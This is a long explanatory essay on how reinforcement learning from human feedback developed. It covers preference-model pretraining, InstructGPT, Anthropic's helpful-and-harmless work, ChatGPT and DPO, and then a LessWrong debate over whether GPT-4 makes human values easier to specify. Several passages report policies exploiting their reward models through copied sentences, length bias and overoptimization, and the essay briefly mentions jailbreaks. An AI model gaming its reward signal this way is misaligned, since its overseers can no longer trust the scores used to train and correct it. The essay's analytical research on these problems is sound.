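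Stiennon and colleagues said they chose summarization because language researchers had long worked on it and because it is a subjective task, so they thought the quality of a summary was hard to measure without human judgment. They also developed the method partly because of a longer-term concern about AI systems that don't do what people want. They considered the errors "fairly low-risk and easy to spot" when a summarizer makes things up, but they expected more powerful systems to make subtler and more serious mistakes.

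### Preferences that people had already left on the web

By the end of 2021, some of the people behind the OpenAI work, including Amodei and Tom Brown, were at a new company, Anthropic. In its first alignment paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) studied a general assistant meant to be helpful, honest and harmless, rather than a model trained for a single task. They argued that researchers who can work on a problem directly should do so unless they have a good reason not to. Alignment researchers used to have such a reason, because "general purpose, highly capable AIs were not available for investigation", but language models had changed that. An assistant that accepts any text can also fail in any number of ways, which the researchers considered useful for finding remaining problems.

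They trained models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion weights, each on 400 billion tokens. Their first experiment used no comparisons. Two of them wrote a prompt of about 4,600 words, containing fourteen invented conversations between a person and a polite, accurate assistant, and put it before the user's request. The large models then behaved like the assistant in the conversations. They also often avoided harmful behavior, although none of the conversations showed a refusal. The researchers did not think prompting would be enough, partly because a prompted model may only imitate an honest speaker and so imply, for instance, that it can book a flight. But prompting gave them a baseline that took little effort, and they wanted to save human feedback for goals that easier methods could not reach.

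The main contribution of "A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment" to reward modeling was preference model pretraining, a way to train reward models with fewer paid labels ("preference model" is the paper's term for a reward model). It adds a training stage between ordinary pretraining and the final training on human comparisons.

1. Pretrain a language model as usual.
2. Gather pairs of texts from public websites where users have already shown which is better. From Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, the researchers took pairs of answers to the same question and ranked them by votes, with a bonus for the answer that the questioner had accepted. From Reddit they took two threads that differed only in the last comment and ranked them by votes. From Wikipedia they took passages before and after an editor undid suspected vandalism, and counted the repaired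 version as better. This came to 5.8 million, 1.1 million and 1.4 million pairs.
3. Turn each ranked pair into two yes-or-no questions. If A beat B, the network should give A a higher score when the word GOOD stands in front of it than when BAD does, and the reverse for B.
4. Train the network on these questions with the usual comparison loss, and at the same time keep training it to predict the text of the better sample.
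5. Fine-tune it on the small, expensive set of comparisons that define the actual task.

Step 3 surprised some of the team because the final task is to rank things, so ranked data should suit it better. On average, the yes-or-no version was about 5 points more accurate after 500 final comparisons and 2 points more accurate after 5,000. Askell and colleagues suggest that a network trained on rankings learns a fixed order of merit, such as Reddit's, and must then unlearn it when the new task ranks things differently. They tested this on an artificial problem with 676 two-letter symbols in an arbitrary order. Training first on a slightly scrambled order helped the network learn the true one, but training first on a badly scrambled order was worse than no extra stage. The yes-or-no version fell in between, which makes it a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know how much the preferences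 of the websites' users differ from those of the final labelers.

Step 4 also mattered, but only the combination of comparison loss and text prediction helped consistently. Networks trained on the comparison loss alone did better than networks that skipped the step when there were few final comparisons, but worse when there were more. Further training on text prediction alone did about as well as skipping the step. The researchers guess that the comparison loss alone rewards trivial cues, such as the length of a text or how often certain tokens occur, and that predicting text forces the network to keep richer features.

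Askell and colleagues measured the benefit on seven tasks: the summary comparisons that Stiennon's team published, the HellaSwag test of common sense, and five sets of ethics questions. With 500 comparisons in the final stage of training, the extra stage clearly improved accuracy in models above about a billion weights and had no noticeable effect on smaller ones. With 5,000 comparisons, large models still gained, but less. The websites had little in common with the tasks, yet training on Stack Exchange answers helped with summaries of Reddit posts. They report the gain as accuracy at a given number of labels, so the result doesn't directly show how many labels the extra stage saves.

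This approach is close to the 2018 agenda's suggestion that existing human text and video could supply feedback. Leike's team had considered paying annotators to make such material usable, but people had already provided annotations for free through votes and reverted edits. The method still depends on human judgments, about 8.3 million pairs of them, but a laboratory has to buy a smaller share. Stack Exchange supplied about 70% of the mixture, so most of those judgments come from whoever votes there.

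The researchers did not train a policy against the reward model in this paper. They reasoned that if a network has trouble recognizing good outcomes, a policy will have trouble producing them, so better reward models should lead to better policies. However, they reported a lack of robustness when a reward model picked the best of many generated Python functions. Giving it more candidates sometimes made its pick less likely to pass the tests.

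### The experiment that was missing

None of these three papers compares a reward model built on a pretrained network with the same network trained from random weights, so although their results suggest that pretraining made reward learning much more efficient, they don't isolate its effect. Ziegler and colleagues put every reward head on GPT-2. Stiennon and colleagues studied size using only pretrained networks, so the gain from size combines the effect of a bigger network with the effect of what it learns from text. Askell and colleagues' models that skipped the extra stage had still been pretrained on 400 billion tokens, so the experiment measures what a second stage of pretraining adds to the first.

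The evidence that pretraining helped reward models is therefore indirect. A few thousand human choices were enough to train a reward model to judge style. Reward models also detected swapped roles, which they could hardly have learned to do from the comparisons alone. Ziegler's team points out that in other language tasks, fine-tuning a pretrained model often did much better than training from scratch on the same labels. Pretraining very likely did help, and the researchers may have left out a from-scratch control because they considered the answer obvious.

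But these papers don't show how large the benefit of pretraining was, and even a large benefit would have two possible explanations. A pretrained network might need fewer labels because it can already interpret text, or because it already contains something like a model of what people approve of, which the preference comparisons only have to identify. Testing against a randomly initialized network would not separate these explanations, since that network would have neither advantage. The distinction didn't matter much to a team that wanted better summaries, but it matters a great deal to anyone who treats the success of these reward models as a sign that human values are easy to learn.

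### The worries of 2018, three years on

In 2018, Leike and his coauthors put the amount of feedback first in their list of obstacles. Christiano recalls that before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought training systems on expensive human evaluations was impractical, so they took little interest in what might go wrong afterwards. By 2021 this objection was much weaker, because tens of thousands of comparisons, which a company could afford, had been enough to train a small model that people preferred to a much larger one.

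Labels were still expensive to collect, though. In 2017 contractors spent three to five seconds on each pair of clips. Stiennon and colleagues list cost among their limitations and say that their training set took thousands of labeler hours. Even if the total was only 2,000 hours, each comparison took nearly two minutes on average. Reinforcement learning for the larger policy took another 320 GPU-days. Researchers no longer doubted that a practical number of judgments could be enough, but they had learned that each judgment needed more care than they first gave it.

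The worry that a reward model fails on unfamiliar behavior also eased, but it did not disappear. One round of labels was enough for style, but for summaries, labelers about two thirds of the time preferred the policy trained with continuing feedback to one trained with the same number of labels collected at the start. Collecting labels in batches made the problem manageable because each new batch covered the latest policy's new behavior.

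The copied sentences, the bias toward length and the effects of strong optimization all show that reward hacking remained a concern. The papers barely tested two other concerns. A bad summary does no lasting harm, so these tasks gave no chance to study mistakes too harmful to make even once. The papers also did little to examine whether a policy trained on a correct reward would pursue what that reward describes, beyond the 2019 check of how close the algorithm came to the best attainable score.

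As models grew, researchers had more reason to doubt that people could judge their outputs. Askell and colleagues had contractors chat with two prompted models at a time and choose the better reply, about 6,000 times. Ratings rose steadily with model size up to 13 billion weights, then barely changed between 13 and 52 billion. The researchers did not believe the two largest models were equally capable. They concluded that the contractors, who had only simple instructions and an incentive to finish quickly, could no longer see the difference.

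## How did RLHF become standard product practice?

The first commercial product to come out of this research was an early version of InstructGPT, which OpenAI put on its API, the service outside developers use to access its models, in January 2021. This version didn't use a reward model. Ouyang and colleagues explain that it had only learned to imitate example answers from contractors. Customers tried it in OpenAI's Playground, a web interface, and OpenAI used their prompts to train a successor with RLHF. Ryan Lowe and Jan Leike, the lead author of the 2018 agenda, led the team that built the successor.

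### The InstructGPT recipe

The earlier language-model work had trained each policy for one task. InstructGPT had to handle whatever customers typed. About 46% of the prompts asked it to generate text of some kind, 12% were open questions, 11% asked for ideas, and only 4% asked for a summary. Training had three stages:

1. Labelers wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts, most of which they had also written themselves. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate these answers.
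2. Labelers ranked the models' answers to about 33,000 prompts, mostly from customers. The researchers trained a reward model on the rankings.
3. The imitation model then practiced on about 31,000 more customer prompts. The reward model scored its answers, and PPO adjusted the policy to raise the scores, with a KL penalty for moving away from the imitation model. This stage used no new human labels.

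A single reward model with 6 billion weights scored the outputs of policies with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion weights, so it was about 29 times smaller than the largest policy. Reward models with 175 billion weights could predict the rankings better, but their training was less stable and they would have greatly increased the compute needed for PPO. In preliminary tests, the small reward model produced equally good policies.

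That reward model started from a GPT-3 model already fine-tuned on public question-answering and reasoning datasets, "mostly for historical reasons". Starting from plain GPT-3 or from the imitation model gave similar results, so the choice of pretrained starting point apparently mattered little. Again, nobody reported a reward model that started from random weights.

### Forty people's preferences

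OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. A screening test measured how often candidates agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better, and how well they answered sensitive prompts. OpenAI couldn't legally hire by demographic group, so it also asked candidates which groups' sensitive topics they felt able to recognize. Of the 19 labelers who answered an anonymous survey, about three quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino (22%), Bangladeshi (22%) and American (17%).

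Screening labelers for agreement with the researchers might produce a reward model that fits only a few like-minded people. To check, Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group who had not taken the screening test or supplied any training data. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original labelers. The researchers also divided the original labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the group left out 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the groups they had trained on, so they had learned more than individual quirks. But the second group came from the same two vendors as the first, so its preferences are weak evidence about the wider public.

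### A small model that people preferred to a large one

Labelers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. When the models were the same size, labelers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a prompt with examples to help it follow instructions.

GPT-3 was a weak baseline because it had not been trained to follow instructions. The imitation model from stage 1 is a stronger baseline, and InstructGPT beat it about 73% of the time at the largest size. Some of that gain may come from more data, since stage 2 used labels on far more prompts than stage 1. Still, this result is better evidence for reward learning than the famous comparison with GPT-3 across model sizes.

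InstructGPT also made up information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% versus 41%) on tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful text, but this advantage disappeared without that request. When the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3, because it had become better at following instructions, whether they asked for respectful or toxic text. During training, labelers had prioritized helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness, although the final evaluation reversed that order.

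The labelers' instructions may have had side effects too. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, the largest model answered that nobody could accurately predict it and listed the factors involved. The researchers suspect that the model hedged like this because they had told labelers to reward humility about what one knows, and the reward model learned that preference.

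### What the training cost

Ouyang and colleagues report training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a million billion operations per second. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. For the largest model, imitation training took 4.9 and reinforcement learning took 60, less than 2% of the pretraining compute.

In OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), Lowe and Leike inferred from this small share of compute that RLHF mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, because so little training can teach only a limited amount. The inference is plausible, but compute is an imprecise measure of what a model learns. A short training run can change behavior a great deal, as the 2019 run with the flipped signs showed.

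RLHF also made the models worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Researchers call such a loss an "alignment tax". Ouyang and colleagues worried that a high alignment tax would encourage people to use more capable but unaligned models. The 2018 agenda had required aligned agents to perform as well as others for the same reason.

Their remedy was to keep predicting ordinary text during stage 3. They added a term to the objective:

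maximize E[r(x, y) − λ·log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))] + γ·E_pretrain[log π(x)]

The first part is the usual reward with its KL penalty. In the second part, x is a passage from GPT-3's pretraining data, and this part increases as the policy assigns x a higher probability. The weight γ was 27.8, and training used eight such passages for every answer the policy generated.

Adding this term reduced the losses on all the tests. The policy overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, but stayed behind on translation and two reading tests. Labelers liked its answers about as much as before. The researchers also tried raising λ, the weight on the KL penalty, instead, but that lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the reading scores. One likely reason is that the KL penalty compares the two models only on answers to customers' prompts, while the added term covers all kinds of text.

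### Anthropic adds harmlessness

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) described Anthropic's version of RLHF a month after the InstructGPT paper. The researchers mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. The crowdworkers talked to a model, which offered two possible replies at each turn, and they picked the better one in the helpfulness task. In the harmlessness task, they tried to get harmful replies, for instance by asking for help with a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful one.

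These two sets of judgments conflict, because a flat refusal is harmless but unhelpful. A reward model trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other. Training on a mixture of both worked, and the exact proportions mattered less as the reward models got larger.

Anthropic's reward models had up to 52 billion weights, compared with 6 billion at OpenAI, and its procedure skipped the stage in which the model learns to imitate written demonstrations. The researchers also updated the reward models and policies about once a week and had crowdworkers talk to the new policies. These updates improved both the policies and the data, much as continuing feedback had done in the Atari experiments. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant's responses to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, though the researchers advise treating this figure with caution.

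Bai and colleagues found that the alignment tax, the loss of ability caused by alignment training, depended on model size. Small models got worse on most tests after RLHF, so a laboratory that had studied only those would have concluded that alignment training damages a model's abilities. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt contained no worked examples and stayed about the same when it did. Models already fine-tuned on code also got better at programming.

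They also tested how long a policy could train before its score became unreliable. They split the comparisons in half, fitted a reward model to each half, trained a policy against one model and graded it with the other. The two models' scores agreed well up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used in training scored the policy higher than the independent one did. Early in training, the gain in reward was roughly proportional to the square root of the policy's KL divergence from the starting model.

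### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a free research preview. OpenAI (2022) described the training as InstructGPT's methods with slightly different data. Human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data, which it had converted into dialogue. The comparisons came from separate conversations between trainers and the chatbot. OpenAI took one of the chatbot's messages, generated several alternatives, and had trainers rank them. It repeated the cycle of ranking and PPO several times.

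ChatGPT was built on a model from the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training in early 2022. Its release combined a familiar training method and a months-old base model with an interface that anyone could use. Alignment researchers disagree about how much of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF.

OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT was often too wordy, and blamed overoptimization and trainers who preferred longer answers that looked more thorough. Stiennon's team had found the same preference for length in 2020. OpenAI also had trouble stopping the model from giving confident wrong answers, partly because reinforcement learning had "no source of truth". A reward model trained on people's choices passes on the errors that those people fail to notice.

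### What "alignment" came to mean

The 2018 agenda defined alignment as behaving in line with a user's intentions, and aimed to achieve this for agents more capable than people. Ouyang and colleagues kept the definition but needed a way to measure alignment, so they relied mainly on labelers' ratings of the answers. The labelers hadn't written most of the prompts and had to guess what the customer wanted, so the researchers say they aligned the model to "the inferred user intention".

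The researchers' and customers' preferences also influenced the training. The researchers wrote the labelers' instructions and settled doubtful cases in a chat room. Customers chose the prompts, and for most of the project OpenAI selected them from a waitlist that had started with its own employees. A customer's goals might also differ from those of the people who use its product. For example, it might want a model that keeps them on the site for as long as possible.

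Harmlessness training changed the meaning of "aligned" again. An assistant that refuses to help plan a robbery is misaligned under the single-user definition, because it acts against its user's intentions, but a company with millions of users wants it to refuse. "Aligned" now also meant acceptable to the people and institutions around the user, a consideration the 2018 agenda had deliberately set aside.

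The companies' own descriptions show how quickly the word became attached to products:

- In January 2022, OpenAI made InstructGPT the default on its API and called it "the first application of our alignment research to our product". It described fine-tuning with human feedback as "a powerful tool for improving their safety and reliability".
- In April 2022, Bai and colleagues wrote that aligned models would probably be "more user-friendly and deployable than their raw counterparts", and saw little reason to release models without alignment training.
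- In November 2022, OpenAI credited RLHF with "substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs" in its ChatGPT announcement, which discusses safety but never uses the word "alignment".

Ouyang and colleagues anticipated the objection that their work was ordinary product development. They acknowledged that companies commonly fine-tune models on human data, but said those companies want good performance on a specific use, whereas they wanted to advance the alignment of general-purpose models. Both efforts can use the same procedure, so the distinction depends on their purpose. It became harder to apply once a general-purpose assistant was itself the product. The researchers also conceded that work on current models doesn't directly address problems that arise only with superhuman systems.

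By 2026, "alignment" was sometimes used even more broadly. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) refers to "explicitly aligning models with reasoning objectives", where an aligned model is one that reasons correctly, regardless of what anyone wants it to do with the result.

### Where rewards come from now

RLHF made preference training standard, but a reward head trained on human comparisons is now one of several options. The table draws on Pan and colleagues and on Wu's 2025 survey, *Sailing by the Stars*.

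| Method | Who or what judges | What supplies the training signal | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | People | A reward head | Human labels cost a lot, and the policy may exploit the score |
| Direct preference optimization | Usually people | The policy's own probabilities | The comparisons stay fixed while the policy changes |
| AI feedback | A language model | Usually a reward head | The judge may favor its own writing, or an answer's position |
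| Generative reward model | A language model | A written critique, sometimes with a score | Some algorithms can't use text directly |
| Verifiable reward | A program | A test result or a matching answer | It works only where a program can check the answer |

Direct preference optimization, the simplification that Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, keeps the comparisons but drops the reward model. Taking logarithms of the exact solution to the penalized objective and rearranging gives:

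r(x, y) = λ·log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + c(x)

The term c(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. In the earlier example with three answers, under the best policy at λ = 1, the probability of answer A fell from 0.60 to 0.28 and that of answer C rose from 0.10 to 0.34. The logarithms of the ratios of new to old probability are about −0.76 for A and 1.22 for C, and they differ by about 2, which is the difference between the two answers' rewards. Engineers can therefore put these log ratios into the Bradley-Terry loss in place of the rewards and train the policy directly on the comparisons.

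AI feedback can replace some of the human feedback. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic's researchers used human comparisons to train a helpful assistant, then used a language model's judgments, guided by written principles, to make it harmless. Such methods usually still train a reward head, and only the source of the comparisons changes. Wu cites a 2023 study that found AI feedback could perform about as well as human feedback.

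In other systems, a language model writes out its judgment of an answer. Wu says these generative reward models have recently become more popular because they can use the reasoning ability of newer models and, unlike models that output only a number, can explain what is wrong with an answer. Some designs have two heads, one for a critique and one for a score.

Verifiable rewards are furthest from the original agenda because they don't require people to compare answers or a network to learn what people like. Wu gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with rule-based rewards for correct answers and the right format. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to the same question and compares each one's reward with the group's average. If two of eight answers are correct and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25, so each correct answer counts as 0.75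 above average and each wrong one as 0.25 below, before any further scaling.

This is a return to programmed rewards, which the 2017 work was meant to avoid. It suits mathematics and code because passing the check comes close to achieving the goal. Pan and colleagues consider RLHF suitable for broad qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness, but not for reasoning that has to stay correct over many steps. No comparable check exists for tact in a reply or fairness in a summary, so training for such qualities probably still relies mostly on rewards learned from human or AI judgments.

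It's harder to say how much each method contributes to the assistants that companies sell in 2026. Wu calls training with scalar rewards the most extensively studied approach, but Wu is describing research papers. Pan and colleagues searched for papers only up to April 2025 and warn that many of the most recent ones had not been peer reviewed. Companies can also deploy methods that differ from the published ones. When OpenAI announced InstructGPT as its default in January 2022, it said in a footnote that the models on its API used a slightly different training method, which it would describe later.

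## Does a pretrained model make human values easier to specify?

Before anyone built reward models on language models, the main argument that alignment would be hard started from how many things people care about. Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrated the argument with a story about a machine in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). Yudkowsky is a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment theory.

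### The Outcome Pump

The machine in the story, the Outcome Pump, resets time with a probability that its user chooses for each outcome. If the reset probability is 99% for heads and 1% for tails, a fair coin comes up tails 99 times out of 100.

In the story, the user sits in a wheelchair outside a burning building while their mother is inside. The Pump doesn't take instructions in English, so the user shows it a photograph of her and makes a reset less likely the farther she gets from the center of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. If the user forbids explosions, she instead falls from a second-story window and breaks her neck.

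Like the best policy under a KL penalty, the Pump multiplies each outcome's original probability by a factor, which here is the chance of no reset. For the coin, this gives 0.5 × 0.01 for heads and 0.5 × 0.99 for tails, or odds of 99 to 1 in favor of tails. The mother dies because the score measures only her distance from the building.

Yudkowsky then lists what else the score would need to cover. The user cares about the mother's health and state of mind, and would rather not lose the family dog in the rescue, but would accept that loss to save her life. Each patch rules out one bad outcome, and the list of patches grows toward a record of how the user would judge every possible future. He measures the complexity of that record by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that would produce it. He argues that this program is finite but not short, and concludes that no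 wish smaller than "an entire human morality" is safe.

Nate Soares, also of MIRI, applied the argument to AI. In a 2016 paper on value learning, he wrote that human preferences are complex and often contradictory, and that extracting them safely from a model of a human would be hard. In a 2017 talk, he used the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares said the first problem with the broom's objective is that it leaves out other things Mickey cares about. He divided the work into finding a learning process that produces the right objective and making sure the system pursues it.

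MIRI didn't expect programmers to write the objective by hand. Its 2017 technical agenda compared specifying values to identifying cats in photographs. Nobody can write a rule that picks out the cats, but a system can learn one from examples. Leike and colleagues made the same comparison for user intentions a year later.

### Values as a concept that a learner finds anyway

The number of examples a system needs depends on what it has already learned. In his August 2020 essay *Alignment By Default*, John Wentworth asked whether a learned world model might contain human values as a natural concept. A natural concept is one that many different learners would arrive at because it summarizes a lot of data. "Tree" is a plausible example, since a learner with this concept can predict a lot about leaves, shade and firewood.

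If human values form a concept with a short description, a network trained to predict what people write will probably learn some version of it, and a few labels may be enough to pick it out. If they are more like a long arbitrary list, each item needs its own evidence. Soares later compared the same two cases to "diamond" and random noise. A sentence about carbon atoms in a lattice describes any diamond, but random noise has no description shorter than itself.

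This is one of two explanations for why reward models built on language models needed so few labels. The other is that pretraining only taught them to read. Wentworth's question was about what a network contains. Nobody had an easy way to check that in 2020, but by 2023 people could ask a chatbot.

### Barnett's argument

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. That October, Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded the company Mechanize, published *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) on LessWrong. It runs roughly as follows:

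1. Specifying human values means having an explicit function that people can use to tell good outcomes from bad. A system that merely understands human values doesn't provide one, because it might lie about them or stay silent.
2. MIRI's researchers said that such a function would be hard to produce, largely because human value is complex.
3. GPT-4 answers ethical questions sensibly and usually does what its user meant, even where the literal words say something else. Asked which outcomes are good, it does nearly as well as an ordinary person.
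4. A programmer can therefore query GPT-4, or a near successor that also handles images, and use its answers as an adequate human value function, where "adequate" means about as good as people.
5. So one part of the alignment problem has turned out easier than MIRI said, and its researchers should become somewhat more optimistic.

In the comments on the post, Barnett said that solving value specification is basically what it takes to build a good reward model, and that reward modeling was the part of alignment where he saw good progress.

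He was careful not to claim that MIRI had expected AIs to misunderstand human values, that GPT-4 cares about those values, or that alignment as a whole is easy. He thought that researchers still did not know how to get a system to pursue a given objective, and that a complete solution would probably require them to work out what a network's internal computations mean, which they were far from doing.

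The argument therefore depends on distinguishing between understanding, specifying and caring, since any of them can occur without the others. A con artist understands what a victim values but doesn't care about it. An automatic test of a computer program specifies the right output without understanding it. A small child may care very much about pleasing a parent but have little idea how.

| Property | What it takes | Where it would be in RLHF | What Barnett claims for GPT-4 |
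|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding values | Predicting what people would approve of | The pretrained layers | Yes, and MIRI always expected this of advanced AI |
| Specifying values | A function that people can query and use | The reward model | Nearly, at the level of an ordinary person |
| Caring about values | Acting in order to bring about what people value | The policy | Nothing |

The third premise is the weakest. Barnett supports it with general experience of the chatbot and an offer to bet, and cites no measurements. GPT-4 had also been through RLHF. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, pointed out that such a model learns to give the answers that raters like, so its answers sound like common sense partly because raters preferred answers that did. Barnett can accept this, since his conclusion is the same whether pretraining or the comparisons produced those answers. But GPT-4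 is then poor evidence about what pretraining alone contributes, for the same reason that the summarization experiments were.

GPT-4's judgments also depend on the description it gets. It will call the outcome terrible if told that a gas explosion has thrown someone's mother out of a building, but it might well approve if told only that she is now fifty meters from the fire. Similarly, the people who judged the simulated robot hand in 2017 had good values, but the camera angle misled them. Even with a function from text to value, a person or another system must still describe the world correctly.

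### Predictions and preferences

Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people approve of. He had always been writing about how to make a system prefer what people value, which is a different problem from making it predict what they value. He argued that engineers have no reliable way to put even one chosen bit of information into a system's preferences, and that the complexity of human values makes this problem harder because specifying them takes a great many bits. In his view, better prediction does little to solve it.

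He repeated the point in May 2024 in a preface to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. The story's Outcome Pump has no mind, so it can't misunderstand a wish. He wrote that the story isn't about an AI, and that he would have used one if he had wanted to say what AIs can't do.

Barnett answered that he had explicitly disowned the claim Yudkowsky was refuting. He said his post was about specifying human values, while Yudkowsky's reply only distinguished understanding them from caring about them. All three MIRI people the post addressed initially read it as making the disowned claim. After a further exchange, one of them, Rob Bensinger, said he now saw how Barnett's claim differed. But he didn't think MIRI had ever considered a usable value function an important part of the problem, or that having one would solve much of it.

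To support his case, Barnett cited an Arbital page that describes the central problem of value identification as finding a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns the value people truly intended. According to the page, such a function "probably solves the whole problem". This page and Soares's division of the work into two parts both suggest that MIRI took specification seriously. But a function that works on any physical state of the universe would have to do much more than a chatbot that judges written descriptions. Barnett seems right that MIRI called specification hard, but it's less clear that MIRI meant the version that GPT-4 comes close to solving.

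One of Yudkowsky's colleagues conceded a smaller point, that neither of them had predicted AI would handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it matched people at general science. He called this an update to some of their models. The order matters because if AI learned what people value only once it was too powerful to control, the knowledge would come too late to use in training it.

Another participant explained why a system's predictions should be much easier to get right than its preferences. A system that reasons badly about what people want probably reasons badly about other subjects too, so general training tends to fix the fault. But a system that doesn't value human welfare makes no worse predictions about astrophysics or economics, so nothing in the training data corrects its goals.

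This account fits pretraining well but applies less well to RLHF, which acts directly on what a model does, and several people in the thread pressed this point. One asked what evidence could show that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and doesn't have them, given that training has made it behave more the way people want. Max H, another commenter, replied that calling these models predictors is mainly a reminder that they output a probability for each possible next token. He considered how they produce those probabilities a separate matter, and doubted that the process resembles human motivation closely enough to be called motivation.

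A third commenter granted that current models care about our preferences, but thought the difficulty was getting them to care *robustly*. A model that did so would have no competing goals, would apply the preferences correctly in new situations, and would continue to do so under much stronger optimization. The commenter would become more optimistic if developers could make language models resist jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's training) without separate filters on inputs and outputs. This was one of the few proposals in the thread that an experiment could settle.

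### What is worth optimizing for

Soares's objection was about specification itself. After several attempts to understand Barnett's argument, he restated it in a form that Barnett accepted. In this version, Soares had once expected that it would take a lot of work to get an AI to say what to do when Alice is in labor and the car has a flat tire. GPT-4 can do this as a by-product of normal training, so, the argument goes, values must be easier to extract from human data than he had thought.

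Soares replied that the hard part of specification was always finding concepts that are "robustly worth optimizing for", rather than working out that one should call an ambulance for Alice. A concept meets that standard if the world is still good after a very powerful system has pushed it as far as it will go. He argued that people's answers to ethical dilemmas don't show which concepts meet it. He recalled Yudkowsky saying long before GPT-4 that the difficulty lies beyond the things people can easily mark as good or bad.

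Barnett thought this underestimated GPT-4, which can discuss fine points of morality well beyond flat tires. He said that if ordinary people can find concepts worth optimizing for, then GPT-4 nearly can. Soares replied that people can't, at least not directly or in a form that one could attach to a superintelligent optimizer.

Barnett then asked whether anyone could. Soares said that sufficiently careful people could do it indirectly, by writing down a pointer to whatever humanity would choose after much more thought. He considered value learning "not all that hard" if such pointers work. But he wouldn't point to a language model's representation of human thought, because small errors in how it represents human reflection could compound over a long chain of reasoning and lead to a very different and probably much worse result.

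Barnett had also asked for a prediction of something that people can do in moral reasoning but models would still be unable to do by, say, 2028. Soares suggested training a model only on text from before 1990, or removing everything the alignment community has written from the training data, and then asking the model what superintelligent machines should do. He didn't expect the next generation of models to come up with the idea of an indirect pointer. He added that this tests the relevant ability only tangentially, since inventing the pointer is mostly a sign of having noticed how hard the direct approach is.

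Soares and Barnett disagreed less than the length of their exchange suggests. Soares estimated that choosing something worth optimizing was less than 20% of the alignment problem, so most of his pessimism would have remained even if he had accepted everything Barnett argued.

### Counting the bits

Much of the thread was about how large a target human values are. Suppose, to use a made-up figure, that writing out a person's judgments from scratch takes a million bits, where each bit answers one yes-or-no question. If a training process had nothing to guide it and picked a goal of that length at random, the chance that the goal matched the person's judgments would be 1 in 2^1,000,000.

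Now suppose that GPT-4 is available and the goal can refer to it. The message can then be "ask GPT-4 what is good", which has 22 characters, or 176 bits at 8 bits per character, down from a million bits. One commenter summarized the dispute as Yudkowsky saying that values are too small a target to hit by chance, and Barnett saying that a very short message now points to them. Barnett called this summary reasonably accurate.

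A commenter replied that "phone a stranger and ask what is good" is also short, at 37 characters, or 296 bits. Programmers could have written that instruction in 2007, when the Outcome Pump story came out, and nobody thinks that telephones solved part of the alignment problem. Like a prompt to GPT-4, the instruction is short because the complexity is in whoever receives it. The commenter wrote that anyone who counts GPT-4 as good news has to show how it helps where phoning a stranger, a moral philosopher or Paul Christiano would not.

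When a similar question came up elsewhere in the thread, Barnett said at first that he was only arguing about how hard specification had turned out to be, not about how much it helps. He later gave a more useful answer, that the function matters because it is explicit and takes little compute, so developers can use it for feedback in training methods such as RLHF.

In an earlier experiment, Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy for two million episodes, each of which needed a score. A stranger who took two minutes per judgment would need about 67,000 hours, or 33 years of full-time work, to score them all. A network does it during the training run. The telephone objection is correct that GPT-4 contains no moral knowledge that people lacked, but reward learning needed a large number of judgments at low cost, and there were always enough people who knew what is good.

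Linch, another commenter, drew a different lesson from the short message. Linch argued that if someone in 2000 had written a hundred-line program that captured human values perfectly, everyone would have concluded that values are fairly simple. Linch saw GPT-4 as a rougher version of that program. GPT-4 stores far more than human values, so the part that represents them must be smaller than the whole network. Barnett largely endorsed this summary but later said that simplicity was not his main point.

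This is also the weaker point, because a large network's ability to represent human values doesn't show that they are simple. Another commenter noted that Yudkowsky traced human values back to the genome, which limits how complex their source can be. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, or six billion bits at two bits each. Even GPT-2 has about four times that capacity, since its 774 million weights take up about 25 billion bits at 32 bits each. It would be more surprising if a tiny network could represent human values.

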